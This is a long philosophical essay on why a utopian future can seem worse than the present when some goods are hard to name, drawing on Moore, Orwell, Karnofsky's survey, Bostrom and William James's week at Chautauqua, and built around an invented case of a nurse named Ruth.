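# Comparing a Utopian Future with the Present When Some Values Are Hard to Name

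## What is compared, and how a value can be hidden

A utopia is a possible future that someone proposes as much better than the present. It need not be perfect, and the proposal may be wrong. Philosophers, novelists and reformers have described such futures since antiquity, and many readers feel uneasy about them even when they accept that each separate change would be an improvement. How much weight that unease deserves is a question for ethics and for value theory, the philosophical study of what makes things good.

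To compare a utopia with the present, a person needs a list of goods and some idea of how much of each the two worlds contain. A hidden value is something that makes a life or a world better but is missing from that list. If the present has a hidden value that the utopia lacks, the comparison will overrate the utopia relative to the present, and may even rank the wrong world higher.

Holden Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* gives some evidence that people can approve of the parts of a utopia without approving of the whole. In his survey on fictional utopias, no full description averaged 4 or higher on a five-point scale, while single properties, such as the absence of hunger or of violent conflict, scored 4.5 or higher. This does not show that the full descriptions lacked an important good, since they also gave readers more details to dislike.

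### The case of Ruth

In an invented case, a commission on the long-term future shows Ruth, a district nurse in her fifties, a description of life two centuries from now. Medicine has ended disease, nobody is poor, and machines do all the work anyone needs done, so nobody has to take a job. People live long lives, keep their friends, study what interests them and make music. The commission's list of goods contains health, long life, comfort, safety, free time, friendship, knowledge and pleasure, and the future scores higher than the present on every one. Ruth disputes none of the scores, but when the commissioners ask whether she would vote for policies that lead to this future, she says no. She tells them that something is missing, but she cannot say what.

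The future may lack a good that the commission forgot. Ruth may have status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing one. She may have pictured the future badly. Or she and the commissioners may agree about everything of value in the two worlds but be answering different questions.

### Final and instrumental value

How much Ruth stands to lose depends on the kind of value the missing thing has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the main distinction by asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is perhaps good because it brings them pleasure. This chain of reasons has to stop at something whose goodness does not derive from anything further. That thing has final value, which means it is valuable for its own sake. Something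 has instrumental value because of what it brings about, as a dentist's drill does.

Many philosophers write "intrinsic" where this account has "final". In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) distinguish intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties, from final value, which a thing has as an end. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, also warns against conflating the two. For example, the owner of a wedding ring may value it for its own sake because of who once wore it, and an exact copy would not replace it. A utopia might likewise contain perfect copies of present goods and still lack what people valued in the originals.

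Necessary work is the obvious thing to examine in Ruth's case. The commission treats work as instrumental, something people do to get food, shelter and care. If work has only instrumental value, nothing is lost when machines supply these things instead. But if being of use to other people also has final value, the end of necessary work removes a good, and a list that includes free time but not being of use will show only the gain.

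In *The Ideal*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) argues that utopian writers concentrate on removing the great evils of the present and pay too little attention to the goodness of what they keep. They also treat mere means as goods in themselves, and they leave out great goods that would be as easy to attain as many of the changes they recommend. Which things are mere means is contestable. Moore's example is freedom, but William Frankena, a later American philosopher, included freedom in his own list of things good in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Frankena's list as one of the most comprehensive anyone has suggested. It includes life, consciousness, adventure, novelty and good reputation. Even so, the encyclopedia notes that the list conspicuously omits the value some people find in wilderness and animal species, though Frankena might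 reply that other entries cover it implicitly.

### Three baselines

A baseline is the state of the world that someone compares a utopia with. The most obvious baseline is the present, including malaria, famine and the worst wards Ruth has worked on. If the commissioners asked her whether her patients would have been better off in their utopian future, she would probably say yes. A utopia can lack something important and still seem much better than the present, because every evil it removes counts in its favor.

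A second baseline is the present with its obvious evils removed. Karnofsky starts with a world exactly like today's except that cancer does not exist, then step by step removes other diseases, hunger, non-consensual violence, racism and sexism. He places this world at the conservative end of a spectrum of utopias, with a world of constant maximum pleasure at the radical end. When Ruth uses the conservative utopia as her baseline, the commission can no longer claim credit for ending disease or poverty, because the baseline has neither. Most of the remaining difference is the end of necessary work, and on that point she may well prefer the baseline.

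This second comparison isolates what troubles Ruth, but the improved present may not be a real option if no society can end poverty without changing the rest of life. It is also less like the present than it sounds. A world without disease needs few nurses, so Ruth's occupation has mostly disappeared from the baseline too.

The third baseline is the future people can expect if they do not pursue the utopia, since nobody can vote to make the present last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a basic form of consequentialism in which whether an action is right depends on whether its consequences are intrinsically better than those of any other action open to the person. On that view, Ruth should compare the commission's plan with what would happen without it. In *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) remarks that disasters and setbacks are inevitable whether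 or not people pursue his programme of human enhancement. He also lists, among the dangers of technological change, the gradual erosion of things that are hard to quantify, such as close relationships and ecological diversity. If the good Ruth would miss is already eroding, refusing the plan may not save it.

The verdict can change while the values stay fixed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the unlisted good is being useful to others, and that it is worth 30 in the present and nothing in the utopia.

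| World | Listed goods | Unlisted good | Total | Compared with the utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's utopia | 90 | 0 | 90 | |
| Present as it is | 40 | 30 | 70 | worse |
| Present without its plain evils | 75 | 30 | 105 | better |
| Expected future, if progress continues | 65 | 30 | 95 | better |
| Expected future, if things decline | 35 | 20 | 55 | worse |

The utopia wins all four comparisons when only the listed goods are counted. Including the unlisted good reverses two of them. Whether it matters for the third baseline depends on a forecast, so two people with identical values could disagree because one is more hopeful about where the world is already going. Moore would object to adding the values, because his principle of organic unities holds that a whole can be worth more or less than its parts added together. But the example depends only on the order of the totals,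 and a different way of combining the values could produce the same reversals.

People's survey answers also change with the question. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) cites a survey that asked people how long they would like to live, given their own expectations of old age. Only 27% wanted to reach 100 or more. A later question asked whether living to 100 or older would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise, and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress, and 64% said yes despite these added demands. The first question may have made people think of frailty, and the second of dying sooner. The questions differ in other ways too, so the gap is only suggestive. Bostrom conjectures that most people would take a pill for a long and healthy life if the alternative they faced were the default course of ageing, disease and death.

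### Four ways a value can be hidden

If Ruth is right that the commission's list omits something, the reason may be that the good is always present, so people do not notice it. In Ruth's world almost everyone is of use to somebody. If the commission had compiled its list by asking people what they wanted more of, they would have mentioned money, sleep and better knees, but nobody would have thought to mention being needed. Bostrom similarly thinks that the limits of human life, such as a span of seven or eight decades, are so familiar that people often fail to see them as limits. His point counts against Ruth, since familiarity can hide what is bad about the present as easily as what is good.

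People can also feel a value, or the lack of it, without having words for it. In *The Problem That Has No Name*, Betty Friedan (1963) described a dissatisfaction among American suburban wives that each struggled with alone and that the experts who wrote about women never mentioned. *The Feminine Mystique* describes a public image in which science and household appliances had freed the housewife from drudgery and from her grandmother's illnesses, and she had everything that women had ever dreamed of. The commission's future closely resembles this image. But Friedan's housewives were living that life and Ruth is only imagining hers, so their dissatisfaction is better evidence than hers that something was wrong.

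Critics of human enhancement often fear losing something deeply valuable that is "difficult to put into words", as their opponent Bostrom describes it in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. The bioethicist Leon Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, wrote that most people reject human cloning and that it is no surprise they cannot say why. He blamed the loss of a shared language, arguing that cultural change had made it harder to speak about family and procreation and that public commissions had come to accept only utilitarian terms, which count benefits and harms. His best-known claim, quoted by the bioethics news site BioEdge, is that repugnance can express a "deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. His critics answer that disgust is an evolved response, like the one people have to spiders, and a poor basis for policy. Kass conceded that repugnance by itself is not an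 argument, as the magazine Commonweal reports. A feeling that people cannot explain may come from a real value or from a prejudice, and they cannot tell which from how strong it is.

A good can also drop off the list because it comes bundled with something people dislike. Achievement is the clearest example. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product need not be valuable, since there is no value in merely being on top of a mountain. A climber who struggles up Everest has achieved something that a passenger who reaches the summit by helicopter has not. Tying a shoelace is an achievement for a man with one arm, but not for most people. Yet people generally avoid difficulty when they can. A planner who lists difficulty among the evils to abolish will therefore abolish achievement too, and may not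 notice the loss.

Bradford holds that difficulty matters because it exercises the will, which she counts among the characteristic human capacities whose exercise is good. One objection is that people would then have reason to wash their clothes by hand. She replies that they usually have more valuable achievements to pursue, and that many do choose laborious hobbies, such as baking bread when better bread is easy to buy. This reply helps the commission as well as Ruth, because hobbies would survive in a world without necessary work. If Ruth would miss achievement, it must be some kind that hobbies do not supply.

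Finally, a value may be missing from the list because nobody has yet conceived of it. Bostrom suggests that people may be as unable to grasp some very valuable ways of living as chimpanzees are to grasp human ambitions or philosophy. He supports this with the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for a person if and only if that person would want to want it if they were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Something could meet that condition even if no one wants it now. Bostrom uses this to argue for a transformed future, but the present might also contain a good that nobody has a concept of.

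Moore accepts that the best possible world might consist entirely of qualities that no one can imagine. But he says nobody is entitled to claim that it does, because people can compare the value of things only when those things are before their minds. Ruth is a borderline case. Whatever she would miss is part of the present, which she knows well, so it is in a sense before her mind, but she cannot pick it out. A good can also be hidden in several ways at once. Being needed, for example, is familiar, hard to describe and bound up with tiring work.

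### Three questions about the same future

The commissioners asked Ruth how she would vote. Her refusal does not imply that their future is no better than the present, though they may take it that way. Whether a future is better than the present, whether it is near the best possible, and whether people should move towards it are separate questions.

At the start of *The Ideal*, Moore distinguishes three meanings of an ideal state of affairs: the best conceivable, the best possible in this world, and one that is merely very good. A future can be much better than the present and still fall far short of the best possible. Karnofsky's world without cancer is plainly better than today's, but he does not expect it to inspire anyone. Moore also says we can show that a proposed ideal is not the best by finding a great good that it omits, if the omission does not improve the whole. If the commission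 could redesign its future to include the good of being useful without losing anything else, its original design was not the best available. That design might still be much better than the present, even if it had only a small fraction of the value of the best possible future.

What people should do depends on more than the value of the result. Bostrom sorts objections to creating posthumans, by which he means beings with capacities far beyond those of any present human, into five levels. Critics object that it is impossible, that it is too risky or costly, that it would be bad for society, that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, or that even if such lives were as good or better, it would be bad for human beings to become posthuman or to create posthumans. Bostrom defends the value of some posthuman lives. He sets aside risk, cost and social effects, but grants that they matter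 to what people have most reason to do all things considered. Ruth could accept the commission's whole description and still vote no because she expects the transition to go wrong.

How a world comes about can also be enough reason to reject it. Bostrom imagines someone painlessly killing the whole human population and immediately replacing it with an equal number of very similar people. The new world might be as good as the old one, but the replacement would still be a terrible wrong.

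Karnofsky thinks people are entirely justified in resisting a very different world if they have not been through the gradual process that might lead there. He suggests that people alive three centuries ago would find much of modern life horrifying, but that someone who lived through each change in turn might not. He also expects that such steps, if all goes well, will lead to something far better than any utopia people can now describe. On this view, Ruth can reasonably reject the commission's plan while agreeing that the future it describes is better than the present.

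## How good things drop out of descriptions of a better world

The commission in Ruth's case made its future by removing what was wrong with the present: disease, poverty, and jobs that people take because they have to. In *The Ideal*, Moore complains that writers of utopias remove evils in this way without enough regard for what remains. In the same passage, section 111 of *Principia Ethica*, he also criticizes how philosophers have described heaven.

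Moore says that philosophers who propose ideals usually look for the single best thing and imagine a heaven made up of only that. They overlook that two great goods together are often clearly better than either alone, even when one is the lesser good. In a heaven where souls only contemplate God, for example, there is no friendship. Even if contemplation is better than friendship, that is no reason to leave friendship out unless adding it would make the whole worse, which Moore's principle of organic unity allows. Moore thinks that the goods missing from the ideals philosophers have actually proposed would not have made those ideals worse.

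Moore thinks utopias usually have this defect as well as the careless deletion. It is easy to slip into describing a better world by deleting evils. In Scientific American's *What's Your Utopia?*, a student named Jyotsna starts by wanting to fix every problem she sees. She removes environmental alarm, self-seeking politics and the high price of college, and adds almost nothing except a friendship with Robert Redford. Another student, Ryan, thinks some of the conflict in an imperfect world makes it better, because debates are entertaining and competition can give life meaning.

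### What goes when an evil goes

Ryan's answer suggests how deletion can go wrong. Removing an evil leaves the rest of the world unchanged only if nothing else depends on that evil. If the evil makes the world worse by *e*, and the goods that depend on it are worth *d*, removing it improves the world by *e* − *d*. If we leave the dependent goods off the list, we will count the improvement as *e*.

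Sometimes the evil causes the good. People enjoy a hot bath more after a cold walk, so in a world without cold walks they would still have baths but enjoy them less. In other cases the good is logically impossible without the evil. Nobody can forgive unless someone has done wrong, or comfort a person who is not in distress, and no technology will change that. Ruth has often sat with patients who were frightened before an operation. In the commission's future nobody needs an operation, so that kind of comfort disappears, however kind people remain.

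Its disappearance, like that of necessary work, is a loss only if it had final value. If comforting someone is good only because it reduces fear, *d* is zero, but if staying with someone in trouble is also good for its own sake, *d* is more than zero. Nobody would bring back tuberculosis so that nurses could comfort the dying, which shows that *e* is larger than *d*, not that *d* is zero.

A good may also depend on there being some hardship, but not on any particular one. Suppose a village has five hardships, each making life worse by 10. The villagers' habit of helping each other is worth 30 and lasts as long as at least one hardship remains.

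| Hardships removed | Remaining harm | Mutual help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50 | 30 | −20 |
| One | −40 | 30 | −10 |
| Four | −10 | 30 | 20 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A villager could approve of removing any one hardship, or any four, and agree that life with none would be better than her life now. She could still be right that something was missing once the last one had gone. In a real village, the help would probably fade gradually. The numbers also don't show that the village should keep its last hardship. Somebody has to bear it, and preserving other people's neighborliness may be a poor reason to let that person suffer.

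Moore's rule for constructing an ideal allows for cases like this. He says the best state of things that people can construct contains the greatest number of good things and nothing evil or indifferent, provided that neither the presence of the goods nor the absence of the rest makes the whole less valuable. This proviso also covers a stranger case, in which removing an evil leaves every good in place but still makes the whole worse. The village is a simpler case because it has lost a good, and adding up the value of its parts is enough to show the loss.

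### Orwell on permanent happiness

George Orwell thought that most of the happiness people can imagine depends on evils. His essay *Can Socialists Be Happy?* appeared under the name John Freeman in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* five days before Christmas 1943. He begins with the Cratchits, the poor family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who seem to him to be really enjoying themselves because for once they have enough to eat. Their happiness convinces him because it is incomplete, and because Christmas comes only once a year.

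Orwell thinks all attempts to describe permanent happiness have failed. H. G. Wells imagined a future without war, poverty, dirt, disease, hunger, fear or overwork. Orwell agrees that everyone wants to abolish these things, but doubts that anyone wants to live in the world Wells describes. William Morris's *News from Nowhere*, in which everybody is kind and reasonable, leaves him with an impression of "watery melancholy". He thinks even Swift failed. The Houyhnhnms, the rational horses in *Gulliver's Travels*, live without quarrels or insecurity, but also without passion, and they seem rather glad to die. He says religious writers have the same trouble. They can describe hell in detail, but for heaven they fall back on words like "ecstasy" and "bliss".

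Orwell argues that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only by contrast. Overworked and poor people pictured heaven as a place of endless rest, paved with gold. Medieval songs about spring were cheerful because spring meant green vegetables, milk and fresh meat after months of salt pork in a smoky hut. Once the relief becomes permanent, the contrast disappears. He compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

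Orwell's claim about contrast could be about writing or about living, and he moves between the two. Most of his evidence comes from books. A reader may need the pawnshops in the background to believe in the Cratchits' Christmas pudding, but the Cratchits themselves would not necessarily stop enjoying Christmas if Bob earned a decent wage. Contrast also explains some goods much better than others. The joy of a full stomach probably fades when nobody remembers hunger, but Bob's love for his son presumably does not depend on their being poor.

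Orwell still wants to end poverty and create a world in which Tiny Tim's tuberculous leg would be unthinkable. He suggests that the real aim of socialism is human brotherhood, and that happiness may never be more than a by-product. He is in effect naming a good that utopias of comfort leave out. But the people in *News from Nowhere* are kind to each other, and he still found them melancholy. Either their kindness falls short of brotherhood, or adding brotherhood to a description does not make the description attractive.

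He also argues that people often have to aim at things they can see only dimly. In 1943 the world wanted peace, which he thought it had never experienced and could not accurately define. If he is right, Ruth's inability to define what she would miss does not show that she would miss nothing. Her case does differ from his example, because peace has a name and she cannot name what she would miss.

### Dull, homogeneous and alien

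In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky says that utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. Orwell's complaint is close to one of these three.

Utopias sound dull because they lack conflict and challenge. People get satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, or just contending with them. Conflict also helps them form friendships, since jokes are often at someone's expense and people grow close by working or suffering through something together. When Karnofsky thinks about his own life, he thinks a lot about what he hopes for, what makes him nervous and what he has got through. Most utopias seem to him to have less room for these things.

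Utopias sound homogeneous because a writer who wants to show daily life has to show a particular way of living, which will appeal to only a small fraction of readers. If the whole population seems to live that way, the place begins to feel totalitarian. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives, "not all of which we can easily name or describe." A fictional world cannot be as rich as the real one, so people who imagine living in it will often feel that something is missing.

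That last remark comes closest to describing Ruth's objection of anything Karnofsky says, but it does not show that she is right. If people value things they cannot name, a writer cannot name them either, so a description of the future will omit them even if the future contains them. A short description of Ruth's own town would also leave out much of what she loves about it.

Karnofsky argues that utopias sound unappealing because they are hard to describe, and denies that the idea itself is doomed. This is most plausible for homogeneity, since a future can contain many more ways of living than a writer has room to describe. It is less plausible for dullness. If challenge and conflict contribute as much to friendship and satisfaction as he says, a world without them would lose some of both, however well it was described. Karnofsky seems to agree, since one of the futures he sketches keeps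 competition, jealousy and disappointed ambition.

Karnofsky also describes his own reaction to a utopia, the community in *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Its members work about four hours a day, choose their work freely and spend the rest of their time on music, chess, tennis and the like. When Karnofsky reads a summary of the novel, nearly every sentence sounds to him like an improvement on life today, yet he can't help imagining fake smiles, half-hearted tennis and a vague pressure not to complain. The summary itself goes on to describe communal child-rearing, a taboo on thanking people, and a code of conduct supervised by counselors, and by then the place reminds him of Aldous Huxley's dystopia *Brave New World*.

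A writer can avoid these problems by describing only freedom and choice, and letting readers assume they would keep what they like about their own lives. But Karnofsky says that readers then find the future hard to picture, and it does not move them.

### What the survey found

Karnofsky searched existing writings for descriptions of utopias to find out which ones appeal to people. The main anthology he found was almost entirely fiction, and he disliked most of what he read in it. He took the most appealing descriptions, added some of his own and tested them on several hundred people through Positly, an online service for recruiting survey participants. The full descriptions all averaged below 4 out of 5.

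The most popular utopia left people free to do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else. They could buy and sell anything, choose their daily activities and decide how to educate their children. Technology had made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they wanted, and everyone felt happy and fulfilled and had strong friendships. It reminded Karnofsky of the political philosopher Robert Nozick's utopia, in which people form voluntary communities and can leave them to start others. He had not expected it to win, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had centered on government did very badly.

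The single properties that Karnofsky reports as scoring much better are all absences: no hunger, no violent conflict and no discrimination by race or gender. Respondents agreed strongly on which evils to remove, but were less enthusiastic about the worlds that writers had put in their place. Moore thought utopian writers neglected what should replace the evils.

The survey is weak evidence. Its few hundred online respondents mostly leaned left and may not represent the public of any country, let alone people in general. Some of the low scores may reflect weak writing in the descriptions, including Karnofsky's own. His essays also do not quote the survey questions. If people rated the properties by how desirable they were, but the full descriptions by whether they would want to live there, the difference in wording would explain some of the gap.

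An average can also hide disagreement. If 70% of respondents gave a utopia the top score of 5 and the other 30% gave it 1, it would average only 3.8. The full distribution of scores would show whether most respondents were lukewarm about the same utopias or sharply divided over them. Respondents may also have objected to different details of the same description.

### Three explanations of the gap

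If the gap is real and larger than these flaws can explain, the utopias may lack important goods. This fits the villager's judgments, since she approves of removing each hardship but still finds something missing when all of them are gone. But even the most popular description, in which everyone had wealth, happiness, fulfillment and strong friendships, averaged below 4. Unless readers didn't believe that description, any goods missing from it were not the obvious ones.

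The descriptions may instead have been too short. Moore points out that there are so many great goods that any whole containing all of them would be vastly complex. In one paragraph, a writer can mention that people have friends but can't describe any particular friend well enough for the reader to like them. If so, a brief description of a real and happy place would score badly too.

Or readers may have filled the gaps with coercion and sameness, as Karnofsky did with *Walden Two*. The ranking gives this some support, since the winning description ruled out interference and the one about government made it easy to imagine. But people also care about freedom itself, so they may have preferred the winning description because it contained more freedom, without imagining anything sinister in the others.

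A better survey could separate these explanations by changing the descriptions one feature at a time.

| Change | If goods are missing | If the text is too short | If readers imagine coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a real place that people love, just as briefly | High score | Low score | Low score if everyone sounds alike |
| Add vivid detail but no new goods | Little change | Score rises | Score rises if the detail shows variety |
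| Add that people live in many different ways and may leave | Little change, unless freedom was missing | Little change | Score rises |
| Add a suspected missing good, such as work that others need | Score rises | Little change | Little change |

These predictions assume that only one explanation is true, but all three may be partly true. Some of the changes are also hard to make without changing something else. Film and television offer more detail than a paragraph, and Karnofsky, in *Utopia links*, suggests that some ordinary programmes can give a feel for his more conservative utopia. His examples include *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso*, whose plots are mostly about competition and relationships and hardly at all about poverty or violence. He warns that viewers who dislike the characters will not want to live there. If people preferred such a programme to a written utopia,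 the reason might be its detail or the conflict it still contains. To tell which, the researchers would need short and long versions of the same future, each with and without the conflict.

To find out whether readers imagine coercion, researchers could ask them to write down what they pictured before they give a score. Rules and punishments that appear in the answers but not in the text would be good evidence that readers filled gaps in the description. When a description has everyone cheerfully agreeing, it is sensible to wonder what happens to people who disagree. Even if the author intended a world without coercion, a reader who imagines it may be right about what would happen if anyone tried to build that world.

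Researchers would also have to allow for people who do not want to live in the future at all. Jacobin's *Socialism Should Give Us Hope for Tomorrow* (2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 45% of American adults would choose to live in the past, 40% in the present and 14% in the future. A survey that asks people whether they would like to live in a good future it describes may pick up some of the same reluctance, although the Pew respondents were not judging a utopia and many may expect the future to be bad. Also including a future with almost no description would help to show how much of a low score is due to the utopia itself.

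Larger and more varied samples would also help. *Preferences for the long-term future [an abandoned research idea]* proposes representative surveys in several countries, with experiments that give people different framings, information and arguments to see how fragile their preferences are. If one extra sentence changed the scores a lot, the original scores would be weak evidence about what people value. The proposal also raises the worry that the long-term future may be radically unfamiliar and unpredictable. If so, even a careful survey might ask people about futures quite unlike the one that arrives.

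A survey average can't settle whether a good is missing, because everyone might overlook the same good or regret losing something that has no value. But the commissioners could use one of these methods on Ruth straight away, by asking her what she pictured when she read their description. If she imagined inspectors and identical houses, they could correct her and ask for her vote again. If she imagined the future roughly as they meant it and still would not vote for it, they would need to ask what she thought had been lost.

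## Putting a name to what is missing

The American philosopher and psychologist William James spent a week in a place much like the commission's future. He liked it while he was there, felt relieved to leave, and tried to work out why. He gave his answer in "What Makes a Life Significant", the last lecture in *Talks To Teachers On Psychology* (1899), and revised it several times during the lecture.

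### A week at Chautauqua

The place was the Assembly Grounds on Chautauqua Lake, in New York State, where people came each summer for lectures, music and religious services. James describes a forest town of many thousands of people, with a college, model schools, every sort of athletic exercise, a chorus of seven hundred voices and constantly running soda fountains. It had no infectious disease, poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. He went for a day out of curiosity and stayed a week because of its charm and ease.

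As James left Chautauqua, he caught himself saying "Ouf! what a relief!" and wishing for something savage, even something as bad as the massacres of Armenians that had recently been in the news. Chautauqua now seemed too tame, its culture second-rate and its goodness uninspiring. This puzzled him, because the town had achieved on a small scale the security, intelligence, humanity and order that his civilization was striving for. Unlike Ruth, who has only read about her utopia, James had lived in his, so his reaction can't be explained by too short a description.

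His first diagnosis was that Chautauqua lacked "strength and strenuousness, intensity and danger". Good had beaten evil so completely that no danger or trace of the battle remained. He thought that human emotions seem to require the sight of a continuing struggle, and that life becomes ignoble when people merely enjoy the fruits of victory. If he was right, the outlook was bleak, because the whole world seemed to be turning into a larger Chautauqua.

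He gave up this diagnosis on the train to Buffalo, when he saw a workman high on the edge of an iron building frame. Courage and endurance were all around him, on bridges, freight trains and lumber rafts and in mines. He had overlooked them because he was watching life from a distance and expected heroism to look as it does in novels. For a while he agreed with Tolstoy that the patience and courage of working people mattered in life, and that education and social position were only decoration.

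Then he decided that Tolstoy had overcorrected. The people at Chautauqua presumably had inner struggles too, which a visitor could not see. Hard labor was also not enough to make a life significant. Walter Wyckoff had done the kind of labor that Chautauqua lacked, demolishing buildings at West Point as an unskilled worker. He wrote that he and the other men took no pride in the work and had no sense of achievement. They felt only monotony and a longing for the signal to stop.

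James thinks most of them had no ideal. By an ideal he means something a person consciously conceives and finds new, so keeping out of the gutter can be an absorbing ideal for one man and never cross another's mind. Ideals by themselves are worth little, since idle dreamers have plenty. He concludes that a life becomes significant when someone combines an ideal with the courage and endurance to pursue it.

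James admits that this is vague. It also undermines his original complaint, because he says people can achieve this combination in any condition of life, which would include life at Chautauqua. Yet near the end he quotes with approval the English barrister Fitzjames Stephen, who feared that progress might carry millions of people from cradle to grave like passengers on a smooth liner, with little knowledge of the ocean beneath them. That sounds like the first diagnosis. James therefore gives two accounts of what he missed, and if the second is right, Chautauqua may not have lacked it.

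### Hidden, unsettled or passing wants

In *Utopia*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard discuss James's week at Chautauqua. Hanson thinks it supports his view that people have hidden motives, which differ from the motives they believe they have. People seldom discover this, because they seldom get what they say they want and can blame their unhappiness on not having it. Chautauqua gave James what he said he wanted, and for a moment he noticed that he wanted something else. Hanson expects such moments to pass quickly.

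Callard agrees that people know less about their wants than they think, but she doubts that there must already be a definite want to uncover. James may not yet have worked out what he wanted. His wants may even have been incoherent, in which case no place could have satisfied them all.

A third possibility is that James only wanted a change. Hanson mentions that people often take holidays in places where they would not want to live, and he doesn't find this puzzling. After a week of comfort, almost anything harsh might have appealed to James. He gives this reading some support when he says he wanted savagery to "set the balance straight again", and when he later remarks that the outside world may look delightful "for a moment" to someone who has just escaped. Orwell thought people enjoy comfort because it contrasts with hardship, and the reverse may have been true for James.

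These readings imply different outcomes if James stayed for a year. A short break in the middle would help to distinguish them if it offered a change of scene without struggle, such as two weeks at a quiet seaside hotel. Working with the ironworkers would be a less useful break because it would supply both struggle and contrast.

| Reading | A year at Chautauqua | Effect of the break |
|---|---|---|
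| A hidden want for struggle | He is restless throughout, though he may blame other things | Little or none |
| Unsettled wants | His complaint changes as he tries things, and he may end up content or with a new, firm want | Hard to predict |
| An appetite for contrast | He grows more restless the longer he goes without a change | He feels better for a while |

If James only wanted contrast, a month with the ironworkers should also have made him just as relieved to get back to Chautauqua.

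One week is too short to test any of this. James reports no restlessness during his stay, which is odd if the place was frustrating a strong desire, though Hanson could reply that James hid the desire from himself. The people who stayed longest would not provide a good test either, because Chautauqua was a summer resort and most of its visitors went home at the end of the season to lives with ordinary troubles.

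The commission's response should depend on which reading fits Ruth. If she has a hidden want, they should look for it. If her wants are unsettled, there is nothing definite to find yet, and she may have to try things out before she knows what she would miss. If she wants contrast, they may need to add more variety to their future, but not necessarily hardship.

### Changing one feature at a time

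Changing one feature at a time would improve surveys about utopias, and it can also show what one person's complaint is about. Suppose Ruth suspects that her objection has to do with work. The commissioners could ask her to imagine having a job in their future, with regular hours and colleagues she likes, that a machine could do equally well. If she still objects, she would miss more than being occupied. They could then ask her to imagine that a few patients really depend on her but never learn her name. If she finds that future acceptable, she wants to be needed but can do without being thanked.

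James uses this method on Wyckoff's laborers. He asks whether their lives seem undesirable because they are dirty, and answers that the explorer Fridtjof Nansen got much dirtier on his polar expedition. Soldiers have to become more insensitive than the laborers, many heroes have been poor, and missionaries have given up finer pleasures for a task. He finds an admired life with each of these features, so none of them can be the problem. Then he imagines that one man in the gang does the same work but has joined the Salvation Army. That man's life no longer seems barren, because he labors with the Army's message of forgiveness in his heart.

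He was less careful about Chautauqua. He compared the whole town with the whole world outside it, so any difference between them could explain his relief. Harder lectures would have added effort without danger, and a cliff to climb would have added both. Better music would have answered his complaint about second-rate culture without adding either for the audience. If he had imagined these changes separately, he might have seen that effort and danger are different, and that he had no evidence that he missed both rather than just one.

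Even careful use of the method can mislead when the value lies in a combination. James ends by saying that ideals and effort do little for a life separately but a great deal together. In invented numbers, his view might look like this:

| | No ideal | An ideal |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 5 |
| Effort | 5 | 40 |

If someone starts with a life that has neither effort nor an ideal, adding either one alone is worth 5, so they will conclude that neither matters much. But Wyckoff's gang already have the effort, and adding an ideal to their lives is worth 35.

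Testing every combination would avoid this problem, but five features that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024. If we asked Ruth to imagine a thousand futures, we could not trust her answers to the last few hundred. Some features also cannot vary separately. Any real danger at Chautauqua would sooner or later have injured someone, and James would then have been reacting to the injuries as well as the danger.

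### The isolation test

If Ruth does think of a candidate, such as being needed, she can ask whether it is good for its own sake. Moore proposed a test for this in section 112 of *Principia Ethica*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains that we imagine a universe containing only the thing in question and ask whether that universe would be good. According to *Intrinsic value* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, things such as health and a sufficient income seem obviously good, but when we imagine them existing alone, we see that they are good only as means.

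Using this test, Moore concluded in *The Ideal* that by far the most valuable things we know are certain states of consciousness, roughly the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. Chautauqua had both, and James praises its company, its music and the way the town was laid out in the forest. Danger does badly on the test, since a universe containing only a cliff would be no better if the cliff were higher. Effort directed at nothing does not seem to do much better. By Moore's standards, then, James left a place that had the most valuable things we know to look for something worthless.

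But Moore's principle of organic unities lets a thing that is worthless alone add value to a whole. If two parts have values *a* and *b*, the whole they form may have a further value *c*, for a total of *a* + *b* + *c*. He thinks, for example, that admiring a beautiful object is moderately good and the object's existence has little or no value by itself, but that admiring a beautiful object that really exists is much better than the sum of their values. Effort could likewise be worthless alone but necessary for the extra value of pursuing an ideal.

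To test that idea, we would have to isolate the combination by imagining a universe in which someone struggles towards something she believes in. We can do this only if we have already guessed which combination matters, so the test can help Ruth check a suggestion but not think of one.

People also judge the same imagined universe differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore never saw intrinsic value in achievement or in actively changing the world. The economist John Maynard Keynes described Moore's chief goods as timeless states of "contemplation and communion". James would probably have admired the lone struggler, and he and Moore could not use the test to settle their disagreement.

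Ruth's case raises another difficulty, because Moore designed the test to exclude a thing's relations to anything else, and being needed is a relation. If Ruth is alone in the universe, nobody needs her. If we add a patient, we must also add the patient's illness, and then we are no longer judging being needed by itself. Moore can separate some goods from the evils they depend on. For example, he counts compassion, meaning pain at another person's pain, as good in itself, and the pain that prompts it as evil. But a wedding ring imagined alone loses any value it owed to its wearer, because in that case nobody ever wore it.

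### Asking whether restoring it would help

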